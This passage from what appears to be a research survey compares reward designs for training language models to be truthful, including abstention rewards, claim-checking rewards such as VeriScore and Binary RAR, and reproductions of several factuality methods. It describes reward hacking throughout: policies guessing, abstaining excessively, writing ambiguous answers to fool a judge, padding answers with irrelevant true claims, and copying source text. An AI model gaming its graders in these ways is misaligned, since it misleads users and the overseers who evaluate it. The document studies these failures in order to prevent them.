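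| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for guessing | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Abstentions increase with the threshold, as the formula predicts. When abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer, the model almost never abstains. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduces wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to +0.5 reduces wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1, so most of the additional abstentions replace answers that would have been correct.

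Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the average reward when abstentions earn 0. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. Better evidence for the method comes from hard questions that almost no model in the comparison got right. On these, the model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining did so 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with a reward of −1 answered nearly all of them wrongly.

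KnowRL's results are also in the direction the formula predicts. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. In another version, refusing earned −1 instead of +1, the same as a wrong answer, which makes the formula's threshold zero. Refusals then rose early in training but fell again as the model returned to guessing, which Ren and colleagues call reward hacking.

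The size of the change fits less well. The trained model answered about 59% of the questions and got fewer than 3% of those right. A policy that followed the 2/3 threshold would have refused almost all of them. Training left the share of all questions answered correctly at about 1.7%, so the gain came entirely from replacing wrong answers with refusals.

### How GRPO overpays abstention

The threshold compares average rewards, but GRPO trains on advantages, which are each reward's difference from the group mean divided by the group's standard deviation. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *KARL* how this division distorts groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose six of eight rollouts are wrong and earn −1, while two abstain and earn 0. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each abstention gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73. If an abstention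 earns −0.9 instead, it is barely better than a wrong answer, but its advantage is still 0.075/0.0433, or about +1.73, because the mean is now −0.975 and the standard deviation only 0.0433.

With k abstentions in a group of G rollouts and only wrong answers otherwise, the advantage of abstaining is

√((G − k) / k)

The reward for abstaining has dropped out of the formula. It only has to be higher than the reward for a wrong answer.

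Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favour the choice with the lower average reward. If abstaining earns −0.9, the threshold for answering is 5%, so a policy that is right 10% of the time should answer. But in a group with two abstentions and six attempts, all six attempts fail 53% of the time, and each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.73. If one attempt succeeds, each abstention gets −0.27. Averaged over all possible results, abstaining has an advantage of about +0.77. Without the division, the average would be −0.075 and training would favour answering.

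Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are common early in training. Gao, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from two models on two sets of factual questions. Among the groups that affect how often a policy abstains, these were the most common. When they trained with TruthRL's reward in batches of 64 questions, the Llama model soon abstained on every question. All the responses in each group then received the same reward, so the model could not learn to answer again, a failure they call the *abstention trap*.

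### Rewards that depend on the group

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the policy seems able to answer. If at least one rollout in the group is right, an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, it gets +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. On those questions, a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions doesn't push the policy toward or away from abstaining, which leaves the policy time to become more accurate. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question.

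One right answer in a group of attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. A policy with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt produces at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight. In those cases, KARL treats the question as known and penalises abstention, even though nine in ten of the policy's answers would be wrong.

On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the Llama model gave these results without access to documents:

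| Training reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL improved on the untrained model in both respects, but it gave far fewer right answers than the model trained with the plain 1-or-0 reward. Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and an abstention 0, the 1-or-0 model scores highest when the penalty is below about 0.5. KARL scores highest for penalties between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model trained with TruthRL's reward scores highest above that.

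Both stages contribute to this balance. Without the second stage, the model abstained on only 18.0% of questions and was wrong on 31.4%. When the first stage used the 1-or-0 reward for all questions, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage did not reverse this, because it can only reinforce abstentions that the policy still produces.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, replace KARL's yes-or-no test with an estimate. They start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a question, then update on the right and wrong answers in the group. The reward for abstaining is

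0.5 × (2q − 1)

where q is the estimated probability that the policy's accuracy on the question is below 50%. One right answer in six attempts gives q = 94% and a reward of 0.44, while five in six give q = 6% and a reward of −0.44.

CalibraRL also uses the policy's confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. It starts with a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts half the squared difference between the confidence and the correctness (1 or 0). A wrong answer gets −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.05 at 0.3. Neither change removes the distortion that KARL identified. If the six wrong answers in the earlier group are equally confident, the two abstentions still get +1.73.

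Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on three sets of questions, with retrieved documents, and compared CalibraRL with TruthRL's reward. They report precision, the share of attempted answers that are right, which was higher in all six cases. Their other scores allow one to work out the average results:

| Model and reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthRL | 42.2% | 37.5% | 20.3% |
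| Llama, CalibraRL | 36.0% | 49.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 38.3% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen, CalibraRL | 40.0% | 40.8% | 19.2% |

With Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With Llama, it removed about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the higher precision came from answering less. Both models' confidence also came closer to their accuracy. On Natural Questions, Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.318 to 0.193. The paper compares these gaps only with those of the untrained models, so it does not establish that CalibraRL is better calibrated than TruthRL.

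### Abstaining too much

Excessive abstention, like guessing, is reward hacking, because the policy earns a safe reward while becoming less useful. Under TruthRL's reward, a policy that always says "I don't know" earns 0, which is more than a policy earns if it is wrong more often than right. On MuSiQue, a question set that requires multi-step reasoning, Wei and colleagues' Llama model with retrieved documents was right on 15.0% of questions and wrong on 15.9%, so always abstaining would have scored slightly higher. If a household agent's searches still failed half the time, KnowRL's rewards would give it 1 for saying "I don't know" and only 0.5 on average for searching. The agent would then stop searching before it had practiced enough to improve.

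Errors in answer matching add to the pressure to abstain. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a rule-based matcher during training, the model's score fell to −3.6, with 3.6% of answers wrong, which implies no right answers and abstentions on 96.4% of questions. They attribute the collapse to the coarseness of the rule. If a matcher recognises only a share s of right answers, an attempt with probability p of being right earns 2ps − 1 on average, and beats abstaining only when p is above 1/(2s). The tag rule in the small mathematics experiment recognised 31% of right answers. Such a rule puts the threshold above 1, so abstaining would beat even an answer that was certain to be right.

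Gao, Huang and colleagues found that when one judge model sorted outputs into right, wrong and abstaining, the policy learned to write ambiguous answers. The judge could count such an answer as right if it contained the reference answer and as an abstention if it did not, so the policy avoided the penalty for errors. They closed this loophole by first searching outputs for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the rest to the judge.

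The starting model and the training questions can matter as much as the payoffs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, saw KnowRL runs collapse into refusals when they left out its preparatory training on examples. Gao, Huang and colleagues saw the opposite failure with KARL when they trained on questions that the starting model already got right about 90% of the time. Few groups then lacked a right answer, so the policy had few chances to earn a reward for abstaining. It abstained on only 0.5% of the usual test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

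## Rewards that check the claims in a long answer

A long answer is often partly right. A model-written biography of a scientist might give the correct birthplace, the wrong university and an invented prize, and no reference answer could list every true statement it might have included. Developers reward truth in such answers by splitting them into separate claims and checking each one against documents, which gives the scorer evidence that many judge models lack. But the policy still chooses which claims to make, and most hacks of these rewards exploit that choice.

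### From an answer to a score

A claim checker works in stages. A language model first splits the answer into short claims, and a search tool retrieves passages that bear on each one. A second language model then labels each claim as supported or unsupported by the passages. With S supported claims out of T in total,

claim precision = S / T

Suppose the household agent reports, "The blue mug is on the kitchen table, next to the kettle." This contains three claims, about the colour, the table and the kettle. If the camera record supports only the first two, the precision is 2/3.

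*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. It scored claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Precision was 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity's search-based system. It was lower for little-known people and for facts late in an answer. The score excludes cases where the model declines to answer, and Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by declining more often or by stating fewer facts.

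SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks claims with Google searches, so it can cover more topics and more recent events. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes, it also adds a measure of recall based on the answer length people prefer. With K as the number of supported claims expected in a full answer,

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found several faults in SAFE. SAFE extracted opinions and trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number", and it turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and it drops SAFE's relevance check, which had removed some verifiable claims. This was a reasonable choice for evaluation, but a training signal without a relevance check rewards true statements on any subject.

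VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported whether search results contradict it or leave it undecided, so an unsupported claim may still be true. Human annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and the rest undecided. A policy trained on VeriScore therefore loses reward for true claims that a search does not confirm, so training favors well-documented facts.

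### Precision alone rewards saying less

An answer with one true claim has a precision of 1.0, while an answer with forty claims, thirty of them true, has a precision of 0.75. The second is far more informative but earns less. Adding a claim that has probability q of being supported changes the expected precision from S/T to (S + q)/(T + 1), which is an improvement only if

q > S/T

A policy with a precision of 0.75 therefore gains by deleting any claim that is less than 75% likely to pass. Each deletion raises the average, which also raises the threshold for the remaining claims. If the policy could judge its own claims perfectly, it would keep only the ones most likely to pass. A policy that judges them less well can stop early, since errors are more common late in an answer.

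*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on precision can make answers much shorter and less detailed. The same effect appeared without reinforcement learning when the researchers sampled ten answers per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

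F1@K discourages such short answers. With K = 30, an answer with a single true claim scores 0.06, and one with thirty true claims out of forty scores 0.86. But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues object that K is somewhat arbitrary because it is the same for every question in a dataset. F1@K also rewards the number of facts, regardless of which facts the question calls for.

### True claims about something else

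A model can raise precision by adding safe claims as well as by deleting doubtful ones. Adding sixty safe claims to an answer with ten errors in forty claims reduces the share of errors from 25% to 10% without correcting any of them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, calls this redundancy-induced dilution. To counter it, the report's method merges claims with similar meanings and weights each remaining claim by its greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer. A claim from a padding sentence can therefore get a high weight by matching that sentence. Merging removes paraphrases, but the weights do not clearly distinguish a diagnosis from a safe remark about general health.

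An explicit reward for detail increases the incentive to pad. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but little of it was about Wildes.

They therefore proposed a reward with three parts:

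R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims, written S above. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also reduces the reward for very short answers, since one true claim adds only 0.5. As Amatya and colleagues point out, the first part increases with the number of claims at a given precision, even when λ is zero.

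The following example uses λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and natural logarithms. The padded answer adds sixty true claims about immigration law to the mixed answer. The mixed answer is the only one the judge prefers to the starting model's answer.

| Answer | Precision | F/(T + 1) | Detail | Preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse: 1 claim, true | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Mixed: 40 claims, 30 true | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
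| Padded: 100 claims, 90 true | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.94 |

The reward now ranks the mixed answer above the terse one, but the padded answer still scores highest. The mixed answer would win only if μ were above 0.17. However, adding only ten irrelevant claims lowers the reward to 0.82 if the judge then no longer prefers the answer, and it takes 23 to break even. A policy that changes gradually may therefore never reach the heavily padded answer, if the judge detects the first signs of drift.

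Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested the reward on the Llama model. They wrote 7,000 fact-seeking questions with another model, used 3,000 for the preparatory imitation stage and 4,000 for reinforcement learning, and sampled four answers per question. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Running VeriScore's steps in parallel cut the checking time from two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. For evaluation they used the original VeriScore and a stronger judge, GPT-4o, on six sets of questions:

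| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
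| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main published result comes from the version that used only precision and preference, which reduced the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported claims by 23%. The answers therefore became more detailed without the detail term. Adding the detail term to precision alone improved both factual measures but made the answers less helpful, and the researchers found that the model had added general facts that had little to do with the question.

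The precision-only run did not produce shorter answers, perhaps because its formula already included the extra 1 in the denominator. Its answers were not relevant enough, a problem the factual scores do not measure. Adding the preference term corrected this and lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

Training the model offline on pairs of answers chosen for a large difference in precision gave almost the same precision (67.8%) but a preference rate of only 37.8%. This is weak evidence that online training is better, because the offline method had no preference term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also did not have people check the answers. When Amatya and colleagues reran the method with a tenth of the training, precision rose only slightly.

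### One contradiction and the reward is zero

Padding works because true claims can make up for false ones. Binary RAR (Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward), which Chen, Asai and colleagues developed, prevents this by giving an answer a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. Adding true claims to an answer with a detected error therefore leaves its reward at 0.

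The researchers collected web pages for each training question in advance. During training, a search program selects the eight most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter model compares them with the whole answer without first splitting it into claims. This makes the reward two to four times as fast to compute as VeriScore.

They trained two Qwen3 models with each reward. The table gives the share of unsupported claims in long answers, the share of wrong short answers, the score on AlpacaEval (a judge model's comparison of open-ended answers) and the average of ten tests of general ability:

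| Model and reward | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, starting model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| 8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| 4B, starting model | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| 4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| 4B, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

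Binary RAR leads VeriScore by only about three points on long answers from the larger model. Its advantage is clearer on short answers and on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore-trained model lost more than a fifth of its score. Performance in mathematics and coding changed little under either reward. The researchers stopped training when a score for general ability fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the models kept their skills. They also describe no preference term in their VeriScore reward, so the comparison does not test the full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

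General quality still declined when the researchers used a yes-or-no reward that gave 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict led the model to add true but less relevant statements. These results fit the explanation that judging the answer as a whole is what removes the benefit of dilution.

But Binary RAR accepts any claim that the documents neither support nor contradict, including an invented detail that no web page mentions. Search results failed to support 144 claims in Song and colleagues' sample, and contradicted only 9 of them. That sample came from other models and tasks, so the share may differ for Binary RAR. Models trained with Binary RAR did improve on a test that required claims to be supported, so learning to avoid contradictions evidently reduced other unsupported claims too.

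A vague answer such as "He was a lawyer who worked on many cases" also earns a reward of 1. A detailed answer is riskier because every claim has to pass. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with one claim earns 0.95 on average and an answer with twenty earns 0.36. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward would say almost nothing.

The penalty changes this by preserving the starting model's odds between answers with equal rewards. Suppose the starting model gives the twenty-claim answer 95% of the time and the one-claim answer 5% of the time. Even with a very small penalty, the ideal policy would give detailed answers about 88% of the time, choosing versions that pass the check. Actual training is less reliable. In a comparison of penalties, a coefficient of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved detail. But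 the 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiment kept its AlpacaEval score at 0.001, so the coefficient that works probably depends on the model.

On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly removed errors without becoming more informative, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward increased the number of supported claims.

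Abstaining from a short question also earns 1, the same as a correct answer, so by the reward alone, any chance of error makes guessing worse than abstaining. The KL penalty again has to keep the model answering. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which covers facts of varying obscurity, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by 17.9 percentage points on PopQA, to 40.2%, and by 11.5 points on GPQA, to 60.9%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was about the same as before training, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge it didn't use when it abstained.

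### Paying for particular facts

The KL penalty preserves only the detail that the starting model already provides. To ask for more, a reward has to specify what a good answer should include. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a list of required and optional key points for each question. They then trained two models with several rewards, using a support score of 1 if evidence supported every factual sentence and 0 otherwise:

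| Reward | Fully supported answers, Qwen / DeepSeek | Coverage of key points, Qwen / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21% / 21% | 0.46 / 0.36 |
| Support only | 41% / 51% | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Support, detail and preference | 31% / 50% | 0.42 / 0.22 |
| Support, key points and preference | 27% / 38% | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Key points only | 10% / 15% | 0.55 / 0.53 |

Rewarding support alone made answers safer by making them less complete. The DeepSeek model's answers fell from an average of 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6. Adding general rewards for detail and preference, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had proposed, restored little of that model's coverage. Adding a reward for key points increased coverage for both models while keeping support above its starting level, but rewarding key points alone made unsupported statements much more common.

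These results count against the idea that an all-or-nothing reward naturally preserves detail. They do not directly contradict the Binary RAR results, because this reward also rejected sentences that the evidence neither supported nor refuted, and the two studies used different models and training settings.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build the list of facts from the starting model's own answers. They sample eight answers to each question, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the important supported ones as a checklist. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a new claim is true. The factual part of the reward is

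¼ × (checklist facts stated correctly / all checklist facts) + ¼ × (checklist facts stated correctly / checklist facts stated correctly or contradicted) + ½ × (average estimated truth of all claims)

The first term discourages omissions, the second penalises errors about facts on the list, and the third covers claims not on it. Smaller terms reward general quality and format and penalise excessive length. Because the searches run before training, the factual reward takes about 2 seconds per answer to compute, compared with 10.6 seconds for FActScore.

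On a test based on Wikipedia articles, the parts of the reward had opposite effects on a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Factual reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Estimated truth only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Combined | 0.681 | 0.552 |

The combination gained precision without losing recall, though it was much less precise than the model trained on estimated truth alone. The method suits a model that can produce more correct facts than it usually includes in one answer, since the checklist contains only facts from the starting model's eight samples. If all eight leave out an important fact, the model gets no checklist reward for adding it. The truth estimator also works without documents during training, so a claim can score highly because it resembles claims that were true.

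### Copying from the source

If a system gives the model documents to answer from, copying a sentence is an easy way to make a supported claim. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the documents support. If copied sentences are supported at a rate s_c, sentences in the model's own words at a rate s_a, and a share ρ of the answer is copied, then

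R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Copied sentences nearly always pass, so the reward rises with ρ even when the model's own sentences become no more reliable. A copied sentence is grounded in the document but may not answer the question. During GRPO training of a 9-billion-parameter model, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, the share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

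Penalties limited copying but caused other problems. A KL penalty kept copying near its starting level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7% of answers, and the answers had less content. With a penalty on copying, the model refused 64.5% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues instead scored each sentence separately. A sentence scores zero if it is mostly copied, if the question alone is enough to support it, or if the documents do not support it. The method computes a sentence's advantage by comparing its score with those of all sentences in the group of answers, so a sentence that scores zero no longer benefits from the good ones around it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of sentences in the model's own words fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement for one model, whose share of unsupported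 sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

The method still counts close paraphrases as original, although the trained models wrote fewer of them in most settings. It also gives no reward for refusing, and the trained models refused less often even when the documents contained no answer.

### Deciding what to leave out

Calibration-aware generation trains a model to distinguish the claims it considers in its reasoning from those it asserts in its answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to check each step of a model's written reasoning and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then revised the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step. The researchers trained models to reproduce the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. They further trained smaller models to match a larger model's token probabilities on text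 the smaller models had generated. The method uses VeriScore to label training data, not as a reward, so it does not train the policy to find ways to raise the score.

The new method raised the average F1@K of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five sets of questions from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with 68.0 for reinforcement learning with VeriScore and 68.1 with Binary RAR. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6 to 70.6, while VeriScore and Binary RAR each changed that score by at most half a point. Binary RAR's advantage over VeriScore almost disappeared in this comparison, but F1@K does not measure general helpfulness, where the two rewards had differed most.

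The Qwen models' final answers became 56–63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank much less. Some of the omitted material may have been correct, because F1@K does not penalise a model for omitting supported claims beyond K. To test whether the labels influenced the answers, Luo and colleagues changed some labels before the model wrote its final answer. Answers became longer when unreliable steps were marked as reliable, and shorter when reliable steps were marked as unreliable. The labels therefore affect how much the model includes, but the changes in length do not show whether it leaves out the right claims.

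## What truthfulness scores measure, and whether reported gains hold up

Most reported gains in truthfulness come from a few standard tests, none of which measures truth directly. TruthfulQA checks whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods, SimpleQA checks whether its short answers match reference answers, and VeriScore checks whether web pages support the claims in its long answers. A method can therefore raise any of these scores without making answers truer.

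### What each test counts

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people would answer with a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replies "No comment" is fully truthful by this standard, so they scored informativeness separately. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access reached 94% and 87%.

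The test also has a multiple-choice version, which a model can partly solve without knowing the facts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version that pairs each true answer with a false one of similar form and length where possible. *Judging by the cover* reports that a classifier can still distinguish true answers from false ones in this version without the question, using six surface features such as word count, hedging and the number of negations.

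Written answers avoid this shortcut, but researchers grade them differently. Ren and colleagues scored KnowRL's answers by word overlap with reference answers, while Amatya and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers as right, wrong or not attempted. TruthfulQA scores from two papers can therefore measure different things.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one short answer each, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Two annotators had to agree on every answer. A grading model marks a response right if it contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it, wrong if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge, and not attempted otherwise. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also found many near-duplicates, including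 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and cut the set to 1,000 questions.

A common summary of SimpleQA results is the F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With N questions, A attempts and C right answers, it equals

F = 2C / (N + A)

An extra guess raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 6%, for example, gains on average from any guess with more than a 3% chance of being right. The same threshold applies to adding a word to a caption scored by unigram F1. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues point out that the F-score encourages guessing, and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

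A VeriScore result depends on what a search returns. Song and colleagues give the example of a model's claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. VeriScore counted it as unsupported because no search result mentioned the two together, but the researchers searched longer and could neither confirm nor refute it. The settings also vary between papers. Luo and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-5, while Li, Wang and colleagues ran it with an open 72-billion-parameter model and a local copy of Wikipedia.

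Such differences matter because checkers vary in how well they detect errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested popular factuality metrics on sets of answers that got progressively worse, and found that their scores differed significantly in how well they tracked the decline.

### Five methods, rebuilt

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making models more factual. Two of the methods train models on answers collected and scored in advance. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported that one of these, *FLAME*, made answers more factual without making models worse at following instructions. The other, FactAlign, also labels individual sentences as supported or not.

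The remaining three methods use reinforcement learning. KnowRL rewards correct answers, refusals and supported reasoning. The method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which the reproduction calls FactGRPO, uses a reward that combines claim precision with a judge's preference. FAITH estimates whether the model can answer a question correctly, adds that estimate to the prompt and trains with PPO.

Amatya and colleagues first followed each method's own set-up as closely as they could:

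| Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME, AlpacaEval wins against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL's released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
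| FAITH, average gain in precision from PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

None of the methods reproduced completely. FLAME's answers became more factual but less helpful, and on biographies its advantage over standard training was 2.6 points instead of the reported 5.6. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. The retrained version got worse, but it used a smaller starting model and lacked the general preference data in the original recipe. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the published gain depends on those data.

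The released KnowRL model had higher accuracy on the questions it answered than its starting model did, because it attempted only 35 of 500. It refused 93.0% of the questions and got 2 right, whereas the starting model refused 10.2% and got 9 right. Ren and colleagues reported a 40.7% refusal rate on 300 questions, so the released model may differ from the one in their paper.

### The same starting model for all five

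Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all of TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other instructions that call for facts. The table gives the shares of right, unattempted and wrong short answers, with the wrong answers worked out from the other two figures:

| Model | SimpleQA: right / not attempted / wrong | TruthfulQA: right / not attempted / wrong |
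|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 81.2 / 15.4% | 41.6 / 10.8 / 47.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 85.1 / 11.7% | 42.4 / 10.8 / 46.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 81.3 / 15.5% | 43.5 / 11.1 / 45.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 82.2 / 14.6% | 40.3 / 12.4 / 47.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 41.4 / 53.4% | 23.1 / 36.8 / 40.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 0.0 / 95.1% | 17.0 / 2.9 / 80.1% |

No method had significantly higher accuracy than the untrained model on either test. FactGRPO had the highest F-score on SimpleQA, 6.6% against 5.7% for the untrained model, even though its share of wrong answers more than tripled. Only about 4.5% of its additional attempts were right, but that was enough to raise such a low F-score. The untrained model would score higher than FactGRPO if the test deducted more than about 0.05 points per wrong answer.

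On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by about 18 points for FactGRPO and 25 for FAITH. FAITH's answers clearly got worse. FactGRPO gave far fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones, because over a third of its responses neither gave the reference answer nor contradicted it. Some of those responses would count as truthful under TruthfulQA's original standard, which is only that a model assert nothing false, so FactGRPO's score might even have risen under that standard.

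Both falls in accuracy came from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate examples. After that stage alone, accuracy was down to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed it by less than one point. FAITH's examples are short answers to factual questions, and imitating them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

For long answers, two results were significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies scored after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH raised precision from 0.283 to 0.372, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO raised F1@K from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain was no longer significant when K, the number of supported claims expected in a full answer, was increased from 20 to 23.

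### Irrelevant claims

VeriScore doesn't check relevance, so padding like that in the answer about Leon Wildes also earned credit in the reproduction. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. This answer received 0.93 for the factual part of its reward. The methods that gave long answers each produced between 178 and 223 biographies, out of 490, with at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

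Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking because FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims. However, their results don't show that training made such claims more common. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which was at the low end of the range. Its biographies averaged 1.1 irrelevant claims, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On the other instructions, FactGRPO averaged slightly more than the untrained model, 4.4 compared with 4.0.

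The other methods' rewards were also poor indicators of their results. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every reward, FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than the FLAME-trained model's answers.

### How a score can move while the answers stay the same

Some of the largest changes in the study came from rescoring the same answers:

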